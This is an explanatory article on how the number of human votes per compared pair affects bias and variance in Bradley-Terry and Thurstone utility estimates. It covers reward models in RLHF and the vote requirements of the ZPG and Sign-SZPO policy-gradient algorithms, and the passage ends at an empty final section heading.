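# One evaluator or several: how the number of human judgements per pair affects the error of a learned utility

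## What does it mean to learn a utility from human comparisons?

A utility function assigns a number to each item in a collection, such as essays, wines, chess players or a chatbot's answers, with higher numbers for better items. Most people find it hard to assign these numbers directly but much easier to say which of two items is better. Psychologists and statisticians therefore collect such comparisons and estimate the numbers from them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications from wine tasting and university rankings to the development of large language models. In machine learning, a utility function learned this way is usually called a reward model.

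Anyone who collects such data has to decide how many people to ask about each pair. An evaluator (also called an annotator, labeller or rater) is a person who says which of two items is better, and a judgement, or vote, is one evaluator's answer about one pair. A project that can pay for 10,000 judgements could show 10,000 pairs to one evaluator each, or 2,000 pairs to five evaluators each. Which design gives the more accurate utility depends on how evaluators make mistakes and on what the utility is for.

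### Random utility

The standard account of these mistakes goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He noticed that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always pick the same one. He concluded from this, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), that a specimen's perceived excellence fluctuates around a typical value.

The modern version of his idea is the random utility model. Item A has a true utility u(A) and item B has a true utility u(B). On a given occasion the evaluator perceives u(A) plus some random noise and u(B) plus some other random noise, and picks the item with the larger perceived value. If the noise happens to favour the worse item by more than the true difference, the evaluator picks the worse item. The true difference u(A) − u(B) is the utility gap of the pair, and the probability that a randomly drawn judgement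 favours A is the win probability. The function F that turns the gap into the win probability is the link function:

win probability of A over B = F(u(A) − u(B))

F increases with the gap and equals one half when the gap is zero. It is symmetric, so swapping the two items swaps their probabilities.

The shape of F depends on the distribution of the noise. Thurstone used Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and this gives Thurstone's model. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, gives the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues describe a psychological interpretation of the two models that Thompson and Singh proposed in 1967. Suppose that an item sets off many small stimuli in the observer. Thurstone's model follows if the overall impression is the average of these stimuli, and Bradley-Terry follows if it is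 the strongest one. The choice of model rarely matters much in practice, since the two fitted models are usually very similar.

The Bradley-Terry model is the older of the pair in use for ranking players: Ernst Zermelo published it in the 1920s for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Its link is the logistic function:

win probability of A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

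Under this formula, the utility gap equals the logarithm of the odds that the evaluator picks A. The example from here on is a pair with a true gap of 1. The odds in favour of the better item are then e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, which gives it a win probability of 0.731. Roughly one judgement in four goes to the worse item. (Thurstone's model, with noise of the same overall spread, would give a win probability of 0.709.) The win probability rises more slowly as the gap grows. It is 0.881 for a gap of 2, 0.953 for a gap of 3 and 0.982 for a gap of 4, so large gaps are hard to tell apart by counting votes.

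### What comparisons leave open

Adding 10 to every item's utility leaves the gaps between items, and therefore the win probabilities, unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the old utilities from the new ones. Comparisons identify a utility function only up to an added constant. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, follow a common convention and require the utilities to sum to zero. They measure the error of an estimate on differences between items, which the convention cannot affect. If evaluators only compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own undetermined constant, and the votes alone give no basis for comparing the scores of answers to different prompts.

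The unit of the scale comes from the noise. If every utility and the noise doubled, evaluators would make each choice just as often. Thurstone therefore used the spread of the noise on one chosen specimen as his unit. The Bradley-Terry formula sets the unit by fixing the spread of the Gumbel noise, so a gap of 1 is about 0.55 standard deviations of the noise in a comparison. If more attentive evaluators judged the example pair, their noise would be smaller and the fitted gap would exceed 1, even though neither item had changed.

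Noise in the judgements also helps reveal how much better one item is than another. Evaluators who never erred would pick the better item every time, however small its advantage, so their votes would carry no information about the size of the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, with unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise determine how far apart two items' utilities are, while noiseless comparisons determine only their order. The paper adds that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. An analyst who infers gap sizes from vote shares therefore needs the right link function.

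In its usual form, each model's link also assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. Thurstone's general law let the noise vary between items, because he expected an ambiguous specimen to produce more scattered impressions than a clear one. He treated equal noise as the simplest special case and warned against assuming it without an experimental test.

### Pairs, judgements and two kinds of error

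Let N be the number of distinct pairs and M the number of judgements on each pair, so a project collects N times M judgements in total. When the judgements are independent, the number of votes for A behaves like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is the win probability. Han and colleagues use this binomial form and let M vary between pairs.

Now suppose that someone estimates the gap of the example pair, and imagine the whole data collection running again many times with fresh votes. The estimates will scatter. Their variance is the average squared distance from their own mean. Their bias is the distance from that mean to the true gap, the part of the error that survives however many repetitions enter the average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the truth, is the sum of two parts:

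mean squared error = bias² + variance

The identity is exact. Each estimate's error is its deviation from the mean estimate plus the bias. When we square this sum and average over estimates, the cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero.

Suppose the true gap is 1 and the estimates of it average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bias is then 0.2, the variance 0.25 and the mean squared error 0.29. If four times as many judgements cut the variance to a quarter and do not change the bias, the mean squared error falls to about 0.10. Squared bias makes up 0.04 of that, and more judgements of the same kind will not remove it. Such a bias can come from a link function that does not match the evaluators' real noise, or from a taste that all the evaluators share but the true utility lacks, such as a liking for long answers.

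### From votes to a trained language model

The most prominent current use of these models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys it from a statistical point of view. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good answers written by people. They then collect pairs of model-written responses to the same prompt and ask evaluators which response is better. To build the reward model, they replace the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model's parameters until its scores make the recorded votes as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. Each vote adds a penalty that depends on the gap between the two scores. If the reward model gives the example pair a gap of 1, a vote for the better response adds 0.31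 and a vote for the worse one adds 1.31. In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, with a further penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned version. The trained chatbot is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

### Error in what?

A learned utility can be wrong in how it orders two items, in the size of the gap between them, or in its effect on a policy.

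Order is the least demanding of these targets. The estimate for a pair counts as correct if its sign is correct, so a learned gap of either 0.1 or 3 would be correct for the example pair. Developers mostly evaluate reward models this way, using accuracy, the rate at which the model ranks pairs of outputs as the true reward does (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, 2025). *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that order is the right goal for some uses. If a program generates sixteen answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, any transformation of the scores that preserves their order leaves the selection unchanged.

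A learned utility is calibrated if it reproduces the true win probabilities. A learned gap of 3 for the example pair has the right sign but implies that 95 per cent of judgements favour the better item, when the true figure is 73 per cent. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration in its own right, on the Bradley-Terry reward models of the public leaderboard RewardBench2. It leaves out two models trained by quantile regression instead, because their scores cannot be interpreted as utilities of this kind.

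Developers ultimately care about the quality of the resulting policy. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward model matters only insofar as training against it produces a policy that fits human judgements. They also give the formula that connects the reward model's scores to the policy in the ideal case. The trained policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × score), where β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose two responses were equally likely before training and their true gap in score is 1. At β = 5, the better one ends up with 99.3 per cent of their joint probability. If the reward model had learned a gap of 0.4, the figure would be 88.1 per cent, even though the model ranked the two correctly. Reversing the order does the policy almost no harm when the true gap is 0.01,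 but a count of ranking errors gives that pair the same weight as any other.

Gap sizes matter for a different reason when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 3. A 50/50 gamble between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 1.5, so it beats the middle outcome. If the utilities are 0, 2 and 3, the order is the same but the middle outcome beats the gamble. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ordinal data alone are not enough to find the best policy in environments that involve chance. Order alone is therefore enough for picking the best of several finished answers, but not always for choosing a policy.

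Experiments also suggest that a reward model's accuracy at ranking responses can be a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2 correlated negatively with the performance of the language models trained with each reward model, and it was a much worse predictor than accuracy on prompts from the training set. Part of the reason may be that during training a reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, and its accuracy on the benchmark's pairs may have little bearing on how well it ranks those responses.

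### Whose judgements?

It also matters who the evaluators are, which the number M does not specify. Five judgements on a pair might come from one person on five occasions. Thurstone built his law on this arrangement, in which a single observer compares each pair often enough to yield a proportion. Repetition averages out the observer's momentary lapses but not lasting quirks. The observer may also remember an earlier answer and repeat it, in which case the five judgements contain less information than five independent ones.

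Five people might instead share one utility and make mistakes independently. For a given pair, learning that one evaluator picked the worse item then does not change the chance that the next one will. Thurstone extended his law to groups in which each member judges every pair once. He considered this safe for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen.

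The five people might instead want different things. A win probability of 0.731 can arise because everyone perceives the same utility gap of 1 through noise, or because 73.1 per cent of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. One vote from each of a thousand strangers can't distinguish these explanations, but asking each person twice would. In the divided population everyone would repeat their first answer, whereas in the noisy one only about 61 per cent would, if the two answers are independent. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat evaluators as interchangeable and conflicting votes as noise around a common truth. They argue that when people really disagree, fitting a reward model combines their conflicting preferences into a collective one, and that statistical criteria alone are not enough to evaluate it.

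The next sections assume that evaluators share one utility and err independently, because this makes the effect of an extra judgement easiest to calculate. Later sections drop the assumption of independent errors, using measurements on real evaluators, and then the assumption of a shared utility.

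## How wrong is one judgement about a pair, and how much do M judgements help?

One judgement of the example pair, whose true gap is 1, favours the worse item with probability 0.269. If M evaluators judge the pair independently, the simplest way to combine their votes is to take the majority, which identifies the better item more reliably when M is larger. The votes can also be used to estimate the size of the gap, because each item's share of the votes approaches its win probability as M grows. This takes many more votes than finding which item is better, and the estimate is biased even though the vote share is not.

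### Which item is better?

Write p for the better item's win probability. If the judgements are independent, the probability that exactly k of the M votes are wrong is

C(M, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(M − k)

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose which k evaluators err. For odd M, the probability of a wrong majority is the sum of these terms over every k above M/2. With three votes on the example pair, the majority is wrong if two or three evaluators err, which has probability 3 × 0.269² × 0.731 + 0.269³ = 0.178. With five votes the figure is 0.124.

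The gains shrink as M grows, because two extra votes can change the majority only if one side leads by a single vote, and such close results become rarer in larger groups. Going from one vote to three lowers the error by 9.1 percentage points, from three to five by 5.4, and from five to seven by 3.5. The error falls below 5 per cent at 11 votes and below 1 per cent at 23. If a coin toss settles ties, adding one vote to an odd number doesn't lower the error. Ten votes give the same error as nine, for example, because the tenth vote turns correct one-vote leads into ties as often as it turns wrong ones into ties.

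Both the error of one vote and the benefit of adding more depend heavily on the gap. For a gap of 2, the error is 11.9 per cent with one vote, 3.9 per cent with three and 1.4 per cent with five. For a gap of 0.1, it is 47.5 per cent with one vote and still 45.3 per cent with five.

A short counting argument gives an upper bound for any odd M. There are 2^M possible sequences of right and wrong votes, and half of them have a wrong majority. Each of these contains more wrong votes than right ones, and since wrong votes are the less likely kind, its probability is at most (p(1 − p))^(M/2). Therefore

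probability of a wrong majority ≤ ½ × (4p(1 − p))^(M/2)

The bound falls exponentially in M. For the example pair, each further vote multiplies it by 0.887. The bound is loose for small groups, but its long-run rate of decline is right. At M = 5 it is 27 per cent, while the true error is 12 per cent.

For small gaps under Bradley-Terry, the factor per vote is approximately e^(−gap²/8), which is very close to 1. This is because p is about ½ + gap/4, so the better item's expected lead after M votes is only M × gap/2, while chance moves the lead up or down by about √M. The expected lead exceeds the noise only once M is of the order of 1/gap². A normal approximation puts the number of votes needed for a 5 per cent error at about 10.8/gap², which agrees with the exact answer of 11 for a gap of 1 and gives about 1,080 for a gap of 0.1. Few projects would want to pay for so many votes, since near-ties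 are usually the pairs where a wrong order does least harm.

The general result behind these figures is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. If the members of a group are right or wrong independently of one another, and each is right with the same probability above one half, then the probability that the majority is right increases with (odd) group size and converges to 1.

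The random utility model guarantees the second assumption if evaluators share one utility and one noise distribution, because every positive gap then gives p > ½. Without that guarantee, extra votes can increase the error. If some feature of a pair misleads people so that each is right only 45 per cent of the time, one evaluator errs in 55 per cent of cases and a majority of five errs in 59 per cent. Independence also requires more than voting in secret without influencing each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people who do this can still make the same mistakes, because they saw the same misleading evidence or worked in the same noisy room. The entry rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible and considers the claim that larger groups are more reliable to be more defensible.

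### How much better is it?

Under Bradley-Terry the gap equals the log-odds of the win probability, so the natural estimate replaces the unknown probability with the observed vote share:

estimated gap = ln(votes for A / votes for B)

If seven of ten evaluators choose A, the estimate is ln(7/3) = 0.85. If eight do, it is 1.39. This one changed vote moves the estimate by more than half the true gap of the example pair.

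With one vote, the vote share is either 1 or 0, so the formula estimates the gap as plus or minus infinity. The same happens whenever the vote is unanimous, which for the example pair has a probability of 41 per cent at M = 3, 21 per cent at M = 5 and 4.4 per cent at M = 10. Unanimous votes are more common when the gap is larger. For a gap of 3, twenty evaluators all agree 38 per cent of the time. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) describes the equivalent problem for the logarithm of a probability, where the plain estimate has infinite bias at any fixed sample size because there is always some chance of no successes. The estimated log-odds can be infinite in either direction, so its average is undefined.

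Infinite estimates also occur in real data, and software does not always flag them. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season. The Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of their games in that period, so their best-fitting strength was minus infinity. The standard fitting routine reported −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning. Anyone who trusted these numbers would have found no significant difference between the 76ers and the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

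Methods that separately convert each pair's vote share into a gap are feasible only when every pair has enough votes to avoid shares of 0 and 1, which give infinite gaps (Chen, 2023, *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*). A fit that pools votes across many pairs does not need this conversion, and a training algorithm can clip the shares to keep the gaps finite.

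For large M, when unanimous votes are very rare, a Taylor expansion shows how accurate the estimate is. Let s be the share of votes for the better item. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/M. The log-odds function g(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)) has slope 1/(s(1 − s)) and second derivative (2s − 1)/(s²(1 − s)²). For s close to p,

g(s) ≈ g(p) + g′(p)(s − p) + ½g″(p)(s − p)²

The linear term averages to zero, so to a first approximation it contributes variance but no bias. Its variance is the squared slope times the variance of s. The quadratic term has a non-zero average, which is half the second derivative times the variance of s, and this is the bias:

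variance ≈ 1/(M p(1 − p))

bias ≈ (2p − 1)/(2M p(1 − p))

For the example pair, the variance is about 5.1/M and the bias is about 1.2/M. The bias exaggerates the gap because the log-odds curve gets steeper as the vote share moves away from one half. A share that is 0.1 too high raises the estimated gap by 0.59, while a share 0.1 too low reduces it by only 0.46. At M = 100, the bias is about 0.012 and the standard deviation about 0.23, so for a single pair the bias is negligible by comparison.

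The formulas can be badly wrong at small M. If we discard unanimous votes, the exact average of the remaining estimates at M = 5 is 0.73, which is below the true gap, while the expansion predicts 1.24, which is above it. At M = 20 the exact bias is 0.066 against a predicted 0.059, and the exact variance is 0.31 against a predicted 0.25. The variance formula comes within 10 per cent of the exact value at around M = 50, and both formulas are within about 4 per cent at M = 100. Larger gaps need more votes, because the expansion is accurate only when the losing side gets a reasonable number of them.

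The variance formula also shows that the sign of the gap is hard to learn when two items are nearly tied, while its size is hard to learn when the gap is large. For a near-tie, p(1 − p) is close to its maximum of ¼ and the variance is about 4/M. For a gap of 4, the variance is about 57/M. A handful of votes will almost always identify the better item when the gap is 4, but they provide little evidence about whether the gap is 3 or 5. No unbiased estimator can have a lower variance. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) cites a general lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimators, and for the log-odds this bound is also 1/(M p(1 − p)).

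### Adding half a vote to each side

The usual remedy for infinite estimates is to add half a vote to each side before taking the logarithm:

estimated gap = ln((votes for A + ½) / (votes for B + ½))

Kosmidis (2009), in *On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias*, calls this the Haldane-Anscombe correction. The estimate is finite for every possible vote, and its bias is of order 1/M² instead of 1/M.

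The expansion shows why half a vote is the right amount to add to each side. The uncorrected estimate has a bias of (2p − 1)/(2M p(1 − p)). Adding a votes to each side pulls the vote share towards one half and changes the estimated gap by about −a(2p − 1)/(M p(1 − p)), so a = ½ cancels the bias for any value of p.

This cancellation, too, holds only when M is large. With one vote, the corrected estimate is ln(1.5/0.5) = 1.10 if the evaluator picks A and −1.10 otherwise. For the example pair, it averages 1.10 × (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.51, about half the true gap. The table gives exact values for this pair, with ties settled by a coin toss.

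| M | Majority wrong | Vote unanimous | Mean of corrected estimate (true gap 1) | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 17.8% | 41.0% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 12.4% | 21.0% | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 4.4% | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 1.00 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

By M = 5 most of the bias is gone, but the variance has barely changed. It rises slightly between one vote and three, because a single vote allows only two estimates, neither far from zero. With one vote the mean squared error is 1.19, which is worse than assuming every gap is zero (an error of exactly 1 for this pair). Three votes are only slightly better than assuming zero. With five votes the estimate favours the better item seven times in eight, but its typical error is still about 0.9, nearly as large as the gap itself.

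The correction also limits the estimated gap to at most ln(2M + 1), which is 2.40 for five votes, so five evaluators will always underestimate a true gap of 3. *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples* (Agresti, 1999) describes the same defect in confidence intervals for the odds ratio, which compares the odds in two groups. If the analyst adds a fixed constant to every count, the interval can never contain a sufficiently large true value.

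Kosmidis (2013) warns in *Bias in parametric estimation* that less bias does not always mean less error. Suppose we add a whole vote to each side instead of half a vote. For the example pair at M = 5, the average estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.76, so the bias is much larger, but the mean squared error falls from 0.82 to 0.53 because the estimates scatter less. For a gap of 3, however, adding the whole vote raises the mean squared error from 1.14 to 2.15. Stronger shrinkage towards zero reduces the overall error only if most gaps are small, which the analyst often doesn't know in advance.

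Half a vote is not the best constant for every analysis either. Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985), in *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit*, found that the correction did not reliably reduce bias in weighted regressions on log-odds. David Firth's more general 1993 method adds an amount that depends on how strongly each observation influences the fit. For a single pair it reduces to the half-vote correction, and in the basketball example it gives the 76ers a finite strength.

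### Why averaging votes does not average out the bias

If each vote counts as 1 when it favours A and 0 when it does not, the average of the vote share equals the win probability for any M. The vote share is therefore unbiased even at M = 1. The bias in the gap appears when the analyst converts the share to log-odds, because log-odds is a curved function and the average of a curved function is generally not the function of the average. Similarly, as Kosmidis notes, the usual sample variance is unbiased, but its square root is a biased estimate of the standard deviation.

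The order of averaging and converting to log-odds matters. Suppose that 10,000 evaluators judge the example pair. Converting each vote into ±1.10 and then averaging gives a gap of about 0.51, but computing the vote share first and then taking its log-odds gives a figure very close to 1. Collecting more votes will not improve the first estimate. Kosmidis raises the general problem in his 2009 note, where he explains that after a constant correction, the estimate depends on whether the analyst enters the votes separately or as a total.

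No correction can remove the bias entirely if M is fixed. The reason is a result that Paul Halmos published in 1946, and *V-ECE* (2026) includes a short proof of it. An estimator assigns a number to each possible count of votes for A. Its average is the sum of these numbers weighted by their binomial probabilities, which are polynomials in p of degree M, so the average is a polynomial in p of degree at most M. The win probability p is such a polynomial and has an unbiased estimator. The log-odds function goes to infinity as p approaches 1, which a polynomial cannot do, so it has no unbiased estimator.

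An unbiased estimate of the gap becomes possible if the number of votes can depend on the results. Mendo proposes collecting votes until r favour A, then starting a new count and collecting until r favour B, and computing the estimate from the number of votes each stage took. With r = 5, the estimate's variance is below 0.27 whatever the gap. The example pair would need about 25 votes on average, and a pair with a gap of 4 would need about 283. Mendo also notes that no fixed number of votes can guarantee a given accuracy for every win probability.

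## What happens when a training algorithm relies on M votes for each pair?

The gap estimated from M votes on a pair is biased, and averaging such estimates over many pairs does not remove the bias. Some training algorithms compute this kind of average every time they adjust a policy. One is ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), which Zhang and Ying (2024) introduced in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. ZPG improves a policy directly from votes, without fitting a reward model first, and it needs many votes on every pair. Zhang and Ying later proposed Sign-SZPO, which needs only one vote per comparison but has a different weakness.

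### How ZPG uses the votes

In both algorithms, a policy controls an agent, such as a robot, for H steps. The record of these steps is a trajectory, and its utility, called its return, lies between 0 and H. Two runs of the same policy can have different returns because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, so the policy's value V is defined as its average return.

The policy has d adjustable parameters, written together as θ. The gradient of V is the direction in which a small change of θ raises the value fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates the gradient by comparing values at nearby points instead of computing derivatives. Each update has six steps:

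1. Choose a random direction v of length 1 and move the parameters a distance μ along it. This gives a perturbed policy.
2. Run both policies N times to get N pairs of trajectories.
3. Collect M independent votes on each pair and compute the share that favours the perturbed policy's trajectory.
4. Clip each share to keep it away from 0 and 1. The limits are the win probabilities for gaps of −H and H, the largest gaps possible.
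5. Apply the inverse of the link function to each clipped share, which gives an estimated gap, and average the N gaps. The result estimates how much better the perturbed policy is.
6. Multiply this average by d/μ and by v to estimate the gradient, and move θ a short way along it.

Dividing by μ turns a difference in value into a slope. Multiplying by d compensates for a random direction capturing, on average, only 1/d of the gradient.

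Zhang and Ying also give a variant called ZBCPG, which perturbs a random subset of the parameters instead of all of them. It uses the votes in the same way.

### The error bound

After T updates, both algorithms satisfy

expected ‖∇V‖² = O( Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N )

where ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient at a policy drawn at random from those visited during training, and O(·) means "at most a constant times". A gradient near zero means that no small change would improve the policy much, although a very different policy might still be better. The first term falls with more updates, the second with more votes per pair and the third with more pairs per update.

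The bound requires M to be at least of order H², which is 400 for a task of 20 steps if we take the constant as 1. Even above this level, increasing N and T does not remove the second term. Bringing the expected squared gradient below a target ε requires M and N to each grow roughly as 1/ε² and T as 1/ε. The total number of votes therefore grows roughly as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε takes about 32 times as many votes.

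The bound is unsuitable for choosing M because its hidden constants can be enormous. One of them, L, must be at least the steepest slope of the inverse link between the clipping limits. Under Bradley-Terry with H = 20, this slope is about 485 million, and the full version of the bound multiplies the second term by L². A slope this steep only matters for pairs with gaps near 20, which may never occur.

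The bound probably also overstates how slowly the bias falls with M. The proof bounds the bias by the average absolute error of a single pair's estimate, which falls only as √(log M/M). Much of that error is scatter, which averaging over pairs would remove. According to the log-odds expansion, the bias for a fixed gap falls as 1/M once M is large.

### Why more pairs cannot replace more votes

Suppose that H = 20 and that every pair has a true gap of 1 under Bradley-Terry. With one vote per pair, the vote share is 0 or 1. Clipping and inverting it gives an estimated gap of −20 or +20. The better trajectory wins 73.1 per cent of the votes, so the estimates average

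20 × (0.731 − 0.269) = 9.2

The standard deviation of one estimate is 17.7, and averaging over 1,000 pairs reduces it to 0.56. The result is then a precise estimate of 9.2, when the true gap is 1. A million pairs would give 9.2 with even greater precision. More votes on each pair do move the average towards the truth:

| Votes per pair (M) | Average estimated gap (true gap 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 |
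| 3 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1.1 |

Nearly all of the bias comes from unanimous pairs, each of which counts as a gap of 20 or −20 in the average. Tighter clipping limits reduce this bias. Zhang and Ying clip the share at 0.001 and 0.999 in their experiments, which limits the estimated gap to 6.9 under Bradley-Terry, and the average for one vote is then 3.2. However, clipping at these limits always underestimates gaps above 6.9.

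The bias enlarges small gaps by a larger factor than large ones. With one vote and a limit of 20, the estimated gap averages 9.2 when the true gap is 1 and 19.3 when it is 4, so the second gap appears about twice as large as the first instead of four times as large. This distortion can change which policy appears better. A bias that multiplied every gap by the same factor would do little harm, because a smaller step size would compensate.

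The size of the perturbation, μ, also matters. If the algorithm could measure V exactly, μ could be tiny, because the difference in value would shrink along with μ and dividing by μ would recover the slope. But an error in the estimated difference need not shrink, and the gradient estimate multiplies it by d/μ. With d = 100 and μ = 0.1, that factor is 1,000, so an error of 0.01 in the difference becomes an error of 10 in the gradient estimate. Zhang and Ying therefore set μ² to the order of 1/√M or H/√(dN), whichever is larger. With few votes the perturbation has to be large, so the algorithm measures the slope over a longer stretch, along which the slope may change.

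This argument covers the worst case, and the problem is less severe under Bradley-Terry. Its link is symmetric, so swapping two trajectories reverses the sign of the estimated gap. When the two policies are nearly identical, overestimates in one direction therefore almost cancel those in the other. Without this symmetry, the cancellation is not guaranteed. The experiments include an asymmetric link, the Weibull, under which the perturbed policy's trajectory wins a vote with probability 2^(−2^(−gap)). That trajectory wins 70.7 per cent of votes when it is better by 1, but loses 75 per cent when it is worse by 1. With one vote and clipping at 0.001, the estimated gap is +9.4 if it wins and −3.3 if it loses. For two equally good trajectories, the estimate therefore averages 3.1 in favour of the perturbed policy, and step 6 multiplies this by d/μ.

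### A simulation with 1,000 and 100 votes per pair

Zhang and Ying tested their algorithms on a five-by-five grid. About half of the squares carry a random reward or penalty. The agent starts in the centre and moves for 20 steps, and each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.4. A program simulates the evaluators by drawing each vote at random according to the win probability. Every run has 1,000 updates with 1,000 pairs each, so at M = 1,000 one run uses a billion votes.

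The table gives the average return of the final policies under Weibull feedback. The third row is conventional RLHF, whose reward model assumes Bradley-Terry.

| Algorithm | M = 1,000 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 2.13 ± 0.09 | 2.02 ± 0.08 |
| ZBCPG | 1.90 ± 0.09 | 2.16 ± 0.09 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 1.72 ± 0.09 | 1.63 ± 0.09 |

The smaller panel size is 100 in the paper's text and table but 200 in a figure caption. Both are below H² = 400, so the guarantee doesn't clearly cover the smaller panel. Zhang and Ying conclude that the final policy is robust to panel size, although its quality fluctuated more during training when M was smaller.

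The results suggest that a hundred votes per pair can be enough in this environment, but they are weak evidence about the effect of M. With a tenth of the votes, ZPG did slightly worse, while ZBCPG did better by 0.26, an improvement that fewer votes can hardly explain. The error ranges appear to come from running each finished policy many times, so they don't include random variation between training runs, which could account for both changes. The comparison also reveals little about small panels, because most of the bias is gone by M = 100. Neither simulation tests evaluators who share mistakes, since the program draws every vote independently.

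Another experiment in the paper did find a drawback. Several copies of ZBCPG divided a panel of 1,000 between them, for example into five groups of 200, and each copy adjusted its own block of parameters. With more groups, training was faster but ended at a worse policy. The paper attributes the worse policy to the larger bias from fewer votes per pair. That may be right, but the size of the parameter blocks changed along with the size of the groups, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of M.

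### Using only the sign

ZPG needs many votes on each pair because it estimates the size of every gap. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) drops this requirement. The algorithm again perturbs the policy in a random direction, then produces N pairs of batches, where each batch contains D trajectories from one policy. One evaluator judges each pair and votes for the batch with the higher average return. The parameters move in the direction of the perturbation if most of the N votes favour the perturbed policy, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The step length does not depend on the size of the majority.

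The algorithm never inverts the link function, so users don't need to know it. Its guarantee requires only that the link is smooth, symmetric and increasing, with a positive slope at zero.

With one vote on each pair, ZPG is already close to this. Every estimated gap is then +H or −H, so the average is H times the difference between the two policies' shares of the votes. If there is also only one pair per update, both algorithms step forwards or backwards along a random direction, and differ only in the length of the step.

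The bound for Sign-SZPO does not contain M:

expected ‖∇V‖ = √d × Õ( √(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √ε_D )

σ′(0) is the slope of the link at a gap of zero (¼ for Bradley-Terry), and Õ is like O but also ignores logarithmic factors. A steeper link means evaluators are better at telling similar batches apart. The last quantity, ε_D, is the distinguishability limit. If two policies differ in value by more than ε_D, a majority of votes is sure to favour the better one when N is large enough. Below that limit, the majority may favour the worse policy, and more pairs only make the wrong result more certain.

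### When the majority prefers the worse policy

An example in Zhang and Ying's appendix shows how this can happen. One policy always earns a return of 1. A second policy chooses between a safe return of 2 and a gamble that returns 5 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, and it usually gambles. If it chooses the safe option 20 per cent of the time, it is the better policy, with a value of 1.2. Yet in 64 per cent of comparisons it earns nothing and is behind by 1. Under Bradley-Terry, with one trajectory in each batch, it wins only 47.5 per cent of the votes.

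A vote counts only once, whether the gap behind it is 1 or 4, so the rare large wins do not make up for the frequent small losses. ZPG can give the large wins their proper weight if it has enough votes on each pair to estimate the gaps. The second policy's true advantage is 0.20. With a clipping limit of 5, the largest gap possible here, ZPG's average estimate of that advantage is −0.25 with one vote per pair, 0.04 with five and 0.19 with ten.

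Extra votes don't help in the same way when the algorithm uses only the majority answer for each pair. Zhang and Ying suggest that several evaluators could judge each pair and decide by majority, which acts like one evaluator with a steeper link and makes the second term of the bound smaller. They also note that a more step-like link can make policies harder to distinguish. In their example, the better policy needs an advantage of 0.277 to win most of the votes under Bradley-Terry, but 0.375 if evaluators never err. If the advantage is 0.3, the better policy wins 50.7 per cent of comparisons with one vote per pair but only 48.6 per cent when three evaluators decide each pair by majority, so the results over many pairs favour the wrong policy. This happens because the noise in single votes carries information about the size of the gaps, and taking the majority discards part of it.

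The problem would disappear if the link were a straight line over all possible gaps, because the average vote share would then depend only on the difference in value, and the better policy would always win. Larger batches also help, because the average return of a large batch is close to the policy's value. Zhang and Ying prove that ε_D is at most of order H/√D, up to logarithms. For single trajectories this is of order H, the whole range of possible returns, so the general bound is very weak. Halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories per batch, and the evaluator has to judge the average quality of them all. Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to do this accurately for large batches.

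### Comparing the two guarantees

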